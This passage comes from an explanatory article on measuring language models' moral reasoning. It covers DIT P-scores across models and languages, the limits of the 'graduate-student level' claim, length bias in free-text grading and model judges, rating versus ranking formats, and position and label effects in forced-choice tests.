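| Hindi | 25.6 | not tested | 42.4 |

Compared with English, scores fell most in Hindi and Swahili. GPT-4 lost 13 points in Hindi and 8 in Swahili but less than 3 in Spanish and Russian. Llama2-Chat lost 19 points in Swahili, falling to the chance score, and ChatGPT lost 22 in Hindi. ChatGPT gained 3 points in Spanish, the only language in which a model did better than in English.

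Scores on single stories often fell further. GPT-4's score on the Heinz dilemma fell from 64.0 in English to 34.3 in Chinese and 27.0 in Hindi (the chance score is 25). Its score on the Rajesh story was nearly the same in all three languages.

Verdicts also varied by language, though less for GPT-4 than for the other two models. Those in Russian differed most from the rest. Khandelwal and colleagues speculate that the models absorbed the values of each language's speakers, since Russia is far from English-speaking countries on a map of cultural values based on the World Values Survey. But they point out that Russia and China are close together on that map, even though the models' verdicts in Russian and Chinese differed considerably.

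Part of the fall in scores probably reflects technical problems with some languages rather than the models' values. Llama2-Chat sometimes replied in English to prompts in Swahili and Chinese. The researchers had planned to include Arabic but dropped it because two models' answers ran past the length limit. They could not test Llama2-Chat in Hindi for a similar reason, although the paper's introduction describes its Hindi performance as no better than chance.

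ChatGPT's Hindi scores also appear to come from very few answers. A complete ranking of one story always scores a multiple of 10, but an average over 48 rankings will rarely be a multiple of 10. Yet ChatGPT's Hindi averages are exactly 20 on Heinz, 10 on Newspaper, 40 on Timmy, 20 on Rajesh and 30 on Auroria. A handful of usable answers would produce averages like these, so the result may reflect ChatGPT's difficulty completing the task in Hindi more than its moral priorities in that language.

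### Results on the DIT-2

The studies so far used adapted or abridged DIT-1 stories. *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas*, a preprint on models from 2024 and earlier, reports DIT-2 scores for seven chatbots.

| Chatbot | P-score | N2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 | 71.1 |
| Gemini Advanced | 64 | 60.3 |
| Gemini | 58 | 52.1 |
| Grok | 48 | 48.0 |
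| GPT-4o | 44 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 46.5 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 18 | 36.2 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4 have the same P-score, but GPT-4o's N2 score is more than 8 points higher. N2 also uses the ratings, so GPT-4o must have rated post-conventional and personal-interest items further apart than GPT-4 did.

The P-scores probably come from one run per chatbot. The DIT-2's five stories are worth 50 points in total, so a single complete run always gives an even P-score. All seven P-scores are even, which would be unlikely if they were averages over several runs. If each score does come from one run, the study doesn't show how much a chatbot's score varies between runs.

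In *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, Han and Chua (2026) gave the DIT-2 to four newer models, Claude 4, Claude 4.1, ChatGPT 4o and ChatGPT 5, in the last week of August 2025. They used separate prompts for the decision, the ratings and the ranking in each of the five stories, so each run had 15 prompts. They report ten runs per model, or 600 responses in total. The ± figures in the table are standard deviations across runs.

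| Model | Personal interest | Maintaining norms | P-score | N2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 ± 1.14 | 16.4 ± 1.52 | 63.0 ± 1.41 | 65.84 ± 1.47 |
| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 ± 2.51 | 20.0 ± 2.00 | 57.6 ± 1.14 | 58.71 ± 2.22 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 18.8 ± 3.27 | 21.8 ± 3.42 | 59.4 ± 2.88 | 57.94 ± 1.48 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 14.8 ± 1.30 | 21.4 ± 2.07 | 63.8 ± 1.30 | 64.25 ± 1.98 |

The DIT-2 also sorts respondents into seven types, according to which schema dominates their answers and how clearly. All four models fell into Type 7 on every run, so the types don't distinguish between them. Type 7 is the highest type and indicates a clear preference for post-conventional items.

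The order of the models depends on the score. ChatGPT 5 has the highest P-score, followed by Claude 4, ChatGPT 4o and Claude 4.1. Claude 4 ranks above ChatGPT 5 on N2, and Claude 4.1 ranks above ChatGPT 4o. The differences within these two pairs are not statistically significant on either score. The data therefore support ranking Claude 4 and ChatGPT 5 above the other two models, but not ranking the models within each pair.

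Han and Chua write that ChatGPT 5 scored significantly higher than Claude 4 and Claude 4.1 on personal interest, but in the paper's table, ChatGPT 5 has the lowest score of the four models. They seem to have misread the direction of a subtraction. Their table of comparisons lists each Claude score minus the ChatGPT 5 score, and both differences are positive (5.8 and 7.6), so the Claude models scored higher. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the four models in the correct order.

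The number of runs is also uncertain. Claude 4.1's P-scores have a mean of 57.6 and a standard deviation of 1.14, which five whole numbers can produce but ten cannot. Han and Chua may have averaged their ten runs in pairs or analysed only five of them. Either way, the standard deviations do not measure the spread across ten separate runs, although they appear to.

These small standard deviations also measure only how consistently a model answers identical prompts, since Han and Chua used the same prompts on every run. Unlike Tanmay and colleagues, they did not shuffle the items to test whether the answers depend on item order. A model that always ranked the first four items highest, whatever they were about, would have a standard deviation of zero in Han and Chua's design.

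They also calculated each model's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) and named Claude 4 the most consistent. Claude 4 was the most consistent on the N2, personal-interest and norms scores, but on the P-score, Claude 4.1 (1.98%) and ChatGPT 5 (2.04%) were slightly more consistent than Claude 4 (2.24%).

Claude 4.1 scored lower than its predecessor, while ChatGPT 5 scored higher than its predecessor. Han and Chua suggest that frequent alignment adjustments constrained Claude 4.1, and that better architecture and more training data helped ChatGPT 5. They had no access to either model's training and did not test these explanations.

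As of October 2026, no DIT result appears to have been published for any model released in 2026. The newest models with a score are ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.1, which both date from August 2025 and have since been replaced. The nearest recent study, *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), assigns Kohlberg stages to free-text answers instead of using the DIT. It covers six dilemmas and 13 models from 2024 and 2025. Average stages run from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for the largest Qwen3 model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 5.56 and GPT-4o at 5.22. Kohlberg's interviews rarely find even Stage 5 reasoning in people, so on this measure every model scores higher than nearly everyone his method was designed for. The DIT results are less extreme, since even ChatGPT 5 gave more than a third of its ranking points to items below Stage 5.

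### When models take different tests

In Tanmay and colleagues' study, GPT-3 took a different version of the test from the other models. Under its shorter prompt, it gave only a verdict and its top four items, whereas the other models rated all 12 items before ranking them. Writing out ratings might help a model compare the items, or might simply commit it to an early impression. The 26-point gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 therefore reflects differences in both the models and the prompts. However, GPT-3 tended to pick items by their position, which suggests that the shorter prompt was not the main reason for its low score.

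The researchers dropped the Doctor story, about a fatal dose of painkiller, for every model. The models therefore all answered the same stories, but the human norms come from people who answered all six. Such refusals may now be less common. Han and Chua report a full set of responses from all four of their models to the DIT-2, which has a similar story about an overdose for a cancer patient.

PaLM-2's average leaves out the difficult Prisoner story, which it did not answer. If a model has an average of A over n stories, dropping a story on which it scored x changes the average by

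(A − x) ÷ (n − 1).

GPT-4 averaged 55.68 over nine stories and scored 30.65 on the Prisoner story. Leaving that story out raises its average by (55.68 − 30.65) ÷ 8 = 3.13 points, to 58.81. Llama2-Chat did worse on the story, so its average rises more, from 48.90 to 52.85.

The choice of stories can reverse the ranking of two models. PaLM-2's published average of 52.24 is 3.3 points above Llama2-Chat's average over nine stories. Over the eight stories that both answered, PaLM-2 is 0.6 points behind. Tanmay and colleagues allow a fair comparison by giving eight-story averages for all the models, but a reader who takes only one number per model from the paper could easily put the two in the wrong order.

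PaLM-2's average over all nine stories is unknown, but it could range from 46.4, if it had scored 0 on the Prisoner story, to 56.4, if it had scored the maximum of 90. A Prisoner score between Llama2-Chat's 17 and GPT-4's 31 would have given an average of 48 to 50.

The same team handled a missing story differently in the later language study. ChatGPT has no score for the Prisoner story in Hindi, but its published average of 25.63 divides the total for the other eight stories by nine, which counts the missing story as zero. Its average over the eight stories it answered is 28.83, still below the chance score of 31.25 for those stories, so the conclusion about Hindi stands. But a missing answer raised one model's average and lowered another's. A safer practice is to publish every story score, mark the missing ones and compare models only on stories that all of them answered.

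Differences between studies are harder to correct. *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* reports a DIT-2 P-score of 44 for GPT-4o, while Han and Chua report 59.4. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap, because Han and Chua's standard deviation is only 2.88. The two teams may have used different prompts, or OpenAI may have updated the model between the tests. The gap is more than twice the 6 points that separate the highest and lowest of Han and Chua's four models, so ranking models by combining scores from the two studies would be unwise.

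### "Graduate-student level"

The best-known claim from this research is that GPT-4 reasons about morality at the level of a graduate student. It comes from Tanmay and colleagues, who compared GPT-4's score of 55.68 with a norm of 53 to 63 for graduate students. Khandelwal and colleagues later wrote that GPT-4's scores were comparable to those of "philosophers and graduate students", although the first paper gives no norm for philosophers. MINT Research Lab repeats the comparison with graduate students but lists it among findings that suggest competence only if taken at face value.

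The education level a score corresponds to depends on which norm the tester chooses. *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* gives the typical range for graduate students as 38.5 to 42.3, well below the 53 to 63 that Tanmay and colleagues use. GPT-4o's score of 44 is above graduate level by the first norm and at the level of a college student by the second. Samples of graduate students differ in subject, country and decade, and the two ranges may also come from different versions of the test.

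A group average is also a poor guide to individual scores. Rest and colleagues found standard deviations of 10 to 14 points within educational groups. If college students' scores follow a bell curve with that spread and average 43, the middle of the range Tanmay and colleagues cite, then 10 to 18% of them score higher than GPT-4 did. By the same reasoning, many graduate students score lower than GPT-4 did.

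GPT-4's average is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Using 48 versions of each story averages out the effects of item order but not the effects of which stories were chosen, and GPT-4's nine story scores have a standard deviation of 17 points. If the nine stories were a random sample of moral dilemmas, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 42 to 69. A different set of stories could have put the model anywhere from the level of a college student to above the range for graduate students. GPT-4's average also depends on the language of the test, and falls to 42.4 in Hindi, which is within the range for college students.

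In 2023, GPT-4 gave about 56% of its ranking points to post-conventional items on nine stories in English, which is close to the share that graduate students gave in some samples. This does not show that GPT-4 has those students' other abilities. Researchers have found that P-scores in people correlate with comprehension and civic behaviour, but the studies of language models did not measure either of these.

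The grouping of items into schemas also rests on human data. *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* cites an analysis of more than 44,000 people in which DIT items clustered around the three schemas. Someone who favours one post-conventional item therefore tends to favour others, so it makes sense to add them up. None of the studies of language models checks whether the models' answers cluster in the same way, and the large differences between stories are a reason to doubt that they do. GPT-4 gave post-conventional items nearly every available point on the Newspaper story but little more than a random share on the Prisoner story.

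The DIT supplies the considerations for each dilemma, but people facing a real dilemma have to work out for themselves what matters. *Discerning What Matters* compares six leading models with professional philosophers and with people who have no training in ethics. The models generally did better than the untrained people on standard vignettes, but several did worse than them when the researchers mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant details.

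## How fixed options affect differences in length and answering style

A P-score depends only on which items a model picks, so a longer explanation doesn't raise it. In a free-text test, a model that writes 400 words about the Heinz dilemma has more room to mention rights, duties and harm than one that writes 40, and a tester who counts or grades those mentions will tend to give it a higher score.

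### How length enters a free-text score

Some researchers score free text by counting words from a dictionary of moral terms. If two models each use a fairness word once every 20 words, a 200-word answer will contain ten and a 100-word answer five. Dividing the fairness count by the total number of moral words in each answer removes this effect of length.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses shares of this kind. Six models considered whether a witness should report a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative, then answered yes or no with a short reason. The researchers matched the words in each reason to moral foundations. The models used more loyalty words when predicting what people would do than when judging what was right.

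These shares are imprecise. The average reason contained only 5.8 moral words, so one word can shift a share by about 17 percentage points. The dictionary also does not account for context, and it counts "companies" and "familiar" as loyalty words.

The researchers checked whether length had affected the results by rescoring the same reasons with Mformer, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to express each foundation. Mformer scores a passage as a whole, so it should be less sensitive to length. It produced the same patterns across models, across decisions to report or not, and across levels of closeness and severity. The researchers give no figures for this agreement, so the check supports the general shift towards loyalty better than it supports any small difference between two models. They had also asked GPT-5 mini for concise output while leaving the other models on their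 default settings, and rescoring the texts can't show whether that changed what GPT-5 mini mentioned.

Length also affects scores when graders use a rubric, or list of criteria. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each of 1,000 dilemmas, and a language model checks whether a text meets each one. Fewer than one in ten criteria describe something the text should avoid, so an extra sentence is much more likely to gain credit than to lose it, even if the grader has no preference for long answers.

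*MoReBench* also reports a length-corrected score:

corrected score = average score × 1,000 ÷ average length in characters.

If one model scores 60 with 2,000 characters and another scores 40 with 1,000, the correction cuts the first score to 30 and leaves the second at 40, which reverses their order. But the formula assumes that credit grows in proportion to length, so a model that scored 10 with 100 characters would get a corrected score of 100.

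A model that scores low on a rubric may still be able to identify what it left out. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked seven models to write a rubric for each of 100 *MoReBench* dilemmas instead of answering it. They then measured how much of the experts' rubric each model's rubric covered.

| Model | Coverage when writing a rubric (%) | Score for an open answer (%) |
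|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models' open-answer scores span 18.4 points, but their rubric coverage spans only 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best open answers but comes fifth on rubrics, behind two much smaller models. Part of the improvement on rubrics may come from the format, since a rubric is a long list and gives the grader more to match. Zhu and Lazar also point out that a model has to organise considerations into an argument in an open answer, but not in a list. Still, much of the gap between large and small models in open answers seems to reflect which considerations they choose to include. The DIT removes that difference by giving every model the same 12 items.

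### Length bias in model graders

Graders can also prefer longer text for its own sake. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this bias in models that choose the better of two answers:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter.

A judge that is right 80% of the time when the better answer is longer, and 60% when it is shorter, has a length bias of 0.20.

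Length bias differs between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three judge models preferred padded answers, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44. Claude leaned slightly towards shorter answers (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was missing real content, all the judges chose the longer one with an accuracy of at least 0.88.

Instructions also affect how models grade long answers. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), six model judges used a detailed rubric, and most scored wordy answers slightly lower than clean ones. A fixed penalty for length would therefore correct some graders but make others less fair. These experiments did not use moral dilemmas, so anyone using a model to grade moral arguments would need to measure its bias on such arguments.

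### When nearly every answer gets a top grade

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* shows another limit of grading prose. In the study, 13 models answered each of six dilemmas three times under each of three prompts: a plain question, an instruction to reason step by step, and a request to answer as a moral philosopher. AI judges then assigned a Kohlberg stage to each free-text explanation.

| Stage | Model answers | Typical human distribution |
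|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the answers. The average stage was 5.20 with the plain question, 5.48 with step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 with the philosopher role, but these differences were not statistically significant. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but size explained only about 5% of the variation, and even the smallest model averaged 5.17.

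Answer length varied much more than stage did. Models trained for reasoning wrote 387 words on average, general models 241 and coding models 198, yet the type of training had no significant overall effect on stage. Prose style predicted stage better, with correlations of 0.61 for semantic density and 0.55 for syntactic complexity. These correlations do not show that the judges rewarded style, because a more sophisticated argument may need more complex sentences.

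Kohlberg's scale stops at Stage 6, so a test on which almost every answer reaches Stage 5 or 6 has little room to separate models. Each model's average rests on 18 observations, so moving one from Stage 5 to Stage 6 raises the average by 0.06, which is the gap between GPT-4o (5.22) and GPT-OSS-120B (5.28). The averages given by the three judges varied by more than that, from 5.35 to 5.47. The published figures are also inconsistent, since the percentages in the table imply an average stage of 5.12, but the 13 model averages have a mean of 5.38.

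No human graders checked the stages the judges assigned. The judges were trained in broadly the same way as the models they graded. That training rewards talk of rights and human dignity, so the judges may have assigned the top stages too often. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* acknowledges this risk and cites the agreement between its three judges as partial reassurance, but the judges could agree because they share the same bias.

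Some models' explanations did not fit their choices. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B often gave principled justifications for actions that the researchers associated with Stages 3 and 4. Across all the models, though, reasons and actions matched fairly well (Cramér's V was 0.61, where 1 is a perfect association). These mismatches are hard to interpret because, in Kohlberg's theory, people can support the same action with reasons from any stage.

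A model can get the top score on a free-text scale by mentioning a universal principle among other considerations. On the DIT, it has to rank that principle above other items, which makes a perfect score harder to get. But ranking does not guarantee that models' scores will differ much. The four models that Han and Chua tested in August 2025 had P-scores within about 6 points of each other, all well below the maximum.

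### Using a rating scale

Ratings remove the prose from answers, but models can still differ in answering style, such as how much of the scale they use. Some respondents also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. A model might also prefer a particular number, such as 5, whether it means "very relevant" or "hardly relevant".

A tester can detect a preference for particular numbers by reversing the scale. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave the Norwegian version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to six open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters, first with 1 as the low end of a six-point scale and then with 1 as the high end. They subtracted each answer on the reversed scale from 7 to make the two sets comparable. After this conversion, a model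 that always picks 5 would score 5 on the normal scale and 2 on the reversed one.

The questionnaire includes two attention-check items, one that should get a low rating and one that should get a high rating. Three models failed this check on the normal scale. Some of their averages looked close to human ones only because they gave flat or middling answers to everything. Qwen3-8B had a 99% chance of passing on the normal scale but only 30% on the reversed scale, which suggests it was following the numbers more than their meanings. Only Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B passed on both scales.

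Reversing the labels changed the results even for those two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B. Andersen and Dichas compared each model's profile with the average of 1,282 Norwegian respondents, using a squared distance that allows for how much people vary on each foundation. With the labels reversed, the distance fell by about half for both models, from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B, although the questions were the same. When Andersen and Dichas instead told models to answer as a Norwegian respondent, the distance fell by 44 to 77%, so reversing the labels mattered about as much as some changes of persona.

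They could not tell which direction was more accurate, so they averaged the two. This balances the directions but can hide a preference for a particular number. The model that always prefers 5 would average 3.5, the middle of the scale, and look neutral.

Andersen and Dichas also tried showing all the items in one prompt instead of one at a time. Gemma 4 gave usable answers to 27 of the 32 items on the normal scale and 19 on the reversed one, while the three Qwen models gave none. They excluded these runs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how seeing items together affects ratings. But it shows that small models may fail at a long questionnaire for reasons unrelated to morality.

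### Ratings and rankings of the same statements

The most direct comparison of rating and ranking uses personality statements rather than moral ones. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, gave six models the same 120 statements in both formats. In the rating format, models scored how well each statement described them from 1 to 7. In the ranking format, they ordered statements in blocks of three, with each statement in a block measuring a different trait.

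Li and colleagues calculated a consistency index for each format.

| Model | Ranking | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.928 | 0.701 |
| GPT-4o | 0.923 | 0.733 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.901 | 0.668 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.858 | 0.777 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.824 | 0.333 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.784 | 0.853 |

The two columns measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable, even though rankings seem far more consistent for every model except GLM-4-9B. The rating index compares statements that describe a trait with statements that describe its opposite. If a model gives a 6 to both "I worry a lot" and "I rarely worry", reverse-scoring turns the second 6 into a 2, so the gap is 4 and the index is 1 − 4/7 = 0.43. Rating every statement 7 would give an index of 0.14, and rating every statement 4 would give a perfect 1.

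The ranking index measures whether a model ranks the three statements in the same order when they are presented in all six possible sequences. For each pair of statements, it takes the share of sequences in which the model gave its more common ordering. That share is always at least 0.5, and random answers would average about 0.66. On a scale from random answers to perfect consistency, GPT-4o's score of 0.923 is 78% of the way and GLM-4-9B's 0.784 is 37%.

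Most of the models gave noticeably different results on the two kinds of statement when rating them, which is evidence of a problem with the ratings. Acquiescence would have this effect. A ranking can't show it because a model can't put every statement first. However, the higher numbers in the ranking column do not establish that rankings are more reliable.

Li and colleagues also conclude that ranking better captures differences between models, but their results are mixed. Most models had nearly equal ratings for conscientiousness and agreeableness, but scored clearly higher on conscientiousness when ranking was used. The ranking format itself creates part of this gap, because statements about different traits can't share first place. GPT-3.5-turbo differed noticeably from the other models on ratings but was more like them on rankings. Li and colleagues suggest that the rating prompts may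 have distorted its scores. If so, ranking removed a false difference between models, but the study has no independent measure to confirm this.

Findings sometimes hold when the format changes. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 workplace and social scenarios, first choosing among three ways of handling emotions and then rating all three from 1 to 5. The links between the characters' personalities and strategies stayed largely the same. For example, conscientious characters were less likely to express their real feelings in both formats. The comparison involved only one model, so it doesn't test whether the format changes how models compare with each other.

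Other researchers disagree about what fixed options do. According to *GYROval*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that correcting for the order and labels of the options moved survey answers towards random choice. Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural patterns when models could answer freely, while Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers across formats. *GYROval* also cites a warning from survey research that forced choice may replace one response effect with another.

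### What a ranking removes and what it leaves

A simple model of ratings shows which differences disappear. Suppose a model rates item *i* as

rating = a + b × vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the priority it gives the item, a is its general tendency to rate things high, and b (a positive number) is how much of the scale it uses. Changing a or b changes the ratings but never their order, so two models with the same priorities will produce the same ranking.

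A preference for certain kinds of item, by contrast, can change the ranking. If the model also rates lofty wording higher, its rating becomes a + b × vᵢ + c × wᵢ, where vᵢ is the item's priority, wᵢ is how lofty it sounds, and c is the strength of the preference. If a is 0 and b and c are both 1, an item with a priority of 3 and a loftiness of 0 scores 3, while an item with a priority of 2 and a loftiness of 2 scores 4 and ranks first.

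| Difference between models | Effect on a score based only on ranks |
|---|---|
| Length of the explanation | None, if the explanation comes after the choice |
| High ratings or narrow use of the scale | None |
| Agreeing with every statement | None |
| Confusion about which end of a scale is high | Smaller, but a model can still confuse most important with least important |
| Mentioning more considerations | None for items on the list |
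| Choosing what makes a good impression | Smaller if the options are about equally attractive |
| Preferring lofty wording | Remains unless the options have similar wording |

Removing the numerical scale makes the order of the options matter more, because a model may favour the first one. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* notes that forced choice makes it harder for people to fake answers to make a good impression, but does not treat the format as sufficient without a suitable scoring model.

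These benefits apply fully to the DIT's P-score but less fully to N2, which also uses the ratings.

Ranking also leaves out information that a tester may want, including the strength of each preference, the reasons for the order, and any consideration not on the list. For example, two models may put the same item first based on different interpretations of it, and their rankings would not show the difference.

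That last loss could be large. Zhu and Lazar compared expert and model rubrics for another set of 100 dilemmas, chosen because the experts' rubrics seemed to include the most points that the models had missed. They still counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 only in the experts'. Some of the models' extra points may be trivial, but a fixed list would exclude all of them from the score.

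### Reasoning before choosing

When a model writes out reasoning before it answers, the tester doesn't score that text, but the model's choice depends on it. The overall probability of an option is

P(option) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(option | reasoning),

where the sum runs over every piece of reasoning the model might write. Longer reasoning can bring in a consideration that changes the choice, so length can affect a forced-choice score without anyone grading the prose.

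Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, tested whether reasoning before deciding changes models' choices. They gave a range of models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes could save only one of two groups. The models reasoned step by step before deciding in one condition, and decided before explaining in the other. For dilemmas with groups of different sizes, Samway and colleagues calculated a score from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger). The average was 0.641 when models decided first and 0.792 when they reasoned first.

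When models decided before reasoning, they mostly justified their choices by consequences, such as the number of lives saved. When they reasoned first, they chose to save the larger group more often, but their explanations relied more on duties and fairness. A grader who read only the explanations could have concluded that reasoning first made the models give less weight to the number of lives saved, although their choices suggested the opposite.

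Samway and colleagues also compared six models trained to reason at length with similar ordinary models told to think step by step. The reasoning models saved the larger group more often in every pair. The score rose from 0.58 to 0.87 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 0.94 to 0.96 between DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. Both members of each pair reasoned before choosing, so the difference could come from longer reasoning or from other effects of the training. The researchers did not vary length on its own, which would directly test whether verbosity matters.

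Two models with the same priorities can get different essay grades because one writes more. In a ranking or forced-choice test, extra reasoning affects the result only if it changes what the model picks. A tester who wants to know what a model chooses after deliberation may count that change as part of the result. But if one model answers at once and the other first writes a thousand words, the tester can't separate differences between the models from the effect of reasoning first. Where the settings allow it, the tester can run both models with and without prior reasoning and compare them within each condition.

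## Errors that forced choice introduces

A forced-choice test doesn't score a model's prose, but the model's choice can still depend on the order of the options, their labels or the wording of the question. The format can also force a definite answer from a model that would have answered "it depends" if the tester had allowed it.

### Position in the list

Suppose a tester asks a model to choose between two actions, A and B, many times in each order. The model picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when A comes second. The average, 60%, estimates how often the model picks A when position is balanced. The 40-point difference is the position effect.

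Psychologists call this use of several orders counterbalancing. Either order alone would mislead the tester. If A always came first, the model would seem to prefer A strongly, and if A always came second, it would seem to prefer B slightly. But the average alone doesn't show the position effect. A model that picked A 60% of the time in both orders would have the same average, and a model that always picked the first option would average 50%, as if it were evenly divided between the two actions. The tester therefore needs to report the size of the position effect along with the average.

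The order of the options affects a model's answers most when the model is unsure between its top choices. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) summarises earlier work by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found that reordering options could change results by 13% to 85% and traced the problem to this uncertainty.

Answer position affects recent models less, at least on factual questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer through all four positions in a multiple-choice test. When models answered directly in English, accuracy varied by 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and by 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek models using extended reasoning showed almost no position effect. The effect could be larger in other languages, and GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points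 in Chinese even with a prompt to think step by step. The effect may also be larger for moral dilemmas, which often have no clearly correct option to outweigh a model's preference for a position.

The average position effect in current models is modest on moral questions. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested eight models in six languages on up to 105 short moral stories. When the models chose between two lettered statements, they picked the second about 55% of the time, a position effect of 10 points.

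The direction of a model's position effect can change with the format. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports mostly small order effects, but GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view openly. It leaned towards the last option by 12.9 points in a forced choice and 23.3 points in a yes/no question. A tester therefore can't measure a model's position effect once and subtract it from every later test. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that presenting both orders is now standard for pairs.

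### Counterbalancing a long list

Two options have two possible orders, but 12 have 12 × 11 × … × 1 = 479,001,600. No tester can show a DIT story in every order. A Latin square is a small set of orders in which each item appears exactly once in each position. Four items need only four orders:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
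| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In this square, each item also comes directly after every other item exactly once, so no item benefits from always following a weak one. Rotating the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) would balance positions but not neighbours, because B would come directly after A in three of the four prompts.

Tanmay and colleagues used eight item orders across their 48 prompt versions, which reduced the influence of any single order. Eight orders could not put each of the 12 items in every position, because that takes at least 12 orders.

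Rahman and Salam (2026) applied the method to a test with ten options in *CCD-Bench*. They wrote 2,182 everyday dilemmas about matters such as family and work, each with ten answers that reflect the values of ten different groups of countries, such as Nordic Europe or Southern Asia. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible orders, so rather than use them all, they used a 10 × 10 Latin square for each of seven topics. Each answer type appeared almost equally often in each position, with a balance score of about 99.8%.

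The 17 models chose the Nordic answer 20.2% of the time, twice the 10% expected by chance. Position can't explain this, because the Nordic answer appeared in first place no more often than the others. But the models did favour first place. When they chose the Eastern European answer, it was in first place 15.5% of the time and in eighth place 6.4% of the time. Without a position effect, both figures would be about 10%. Rahman and Salam classify the effect as negligible for all ten answer types (Cramér's V was below 0.09). The effect was smallest for the popular Nordic answer and largest for the unpopular Eastern European one.

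A Latin square spreads the position effect evenly but doesn't remove it from individual answers. *CCD-Bench* has 36,977 valid choices, about one per model per dilemma, so each model saw each dilemma in only one order. One order is enough for averages over 2,182 dilemmas, but the DIT-2 has only five stories, so a tester needs to use the full set of orders on every story.

### Labels

A model may also favour a label, such as the letter A or the number 1, whichever option it marks. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* cites work by Zheng and colleagues that traced this bias to the probabilities models assign to the label tokens themselves.

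The remedy is to swap the labels. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026), each answer is labelled A in one version of the prompt and B in the other. Combined with both orders, this makes four versions:

- A: report the colleague. B: keep quiet.
- B: report the colleague. A: keep quiet.
- A: keep quiet. B: report the colleague.
- B: keep quiet. A: report the colleague.

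A tester who always labels the first option A can't tell a preference for first place from a preference for the letter A. Li, Li and colleagues labelled their options this way, so their figures combine the two effects. Testers need to separate the effects to explain an error, but they can balance it without doing so. If a tester reorders 12 items and renumbers them from 1 to 12 each time, a Latin square balances position and number together.

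Label effects can be very small. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found no effect from changing which letter stood for which verdict.

### Yes, no and the wording of the question

A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve of Heinz stealing the drug?" should answer "no" to "Do you oppose it?" Models often answer "no" to both, or "yes" to both. The cause is hard to identify because a model could be reacting to the word "yes" itself, to its position, since it usually comes first in the instruction "answer yes or no", or to the fact that it affirms whatever the question proposes.

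*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these properties. Huang gave 20 dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, testing most models at several reasoning settings, for a total of 1.35 million trials. Each dilemma is a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping to the rule. Huang calls a model's preference between the two its stance, and measured it with three instruments.

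The first is a set of rating scales on which the model rates how acceptable each course of action is, in separate conversations and under 24 combinations of scale and wording. The model's stance is the average rating of the rule-breaking course minus that of the alternative, on a scale from −1 to +1. Equivalent versions of the rating question gave similar results, with a typical spread of 0.10 to 0.21.

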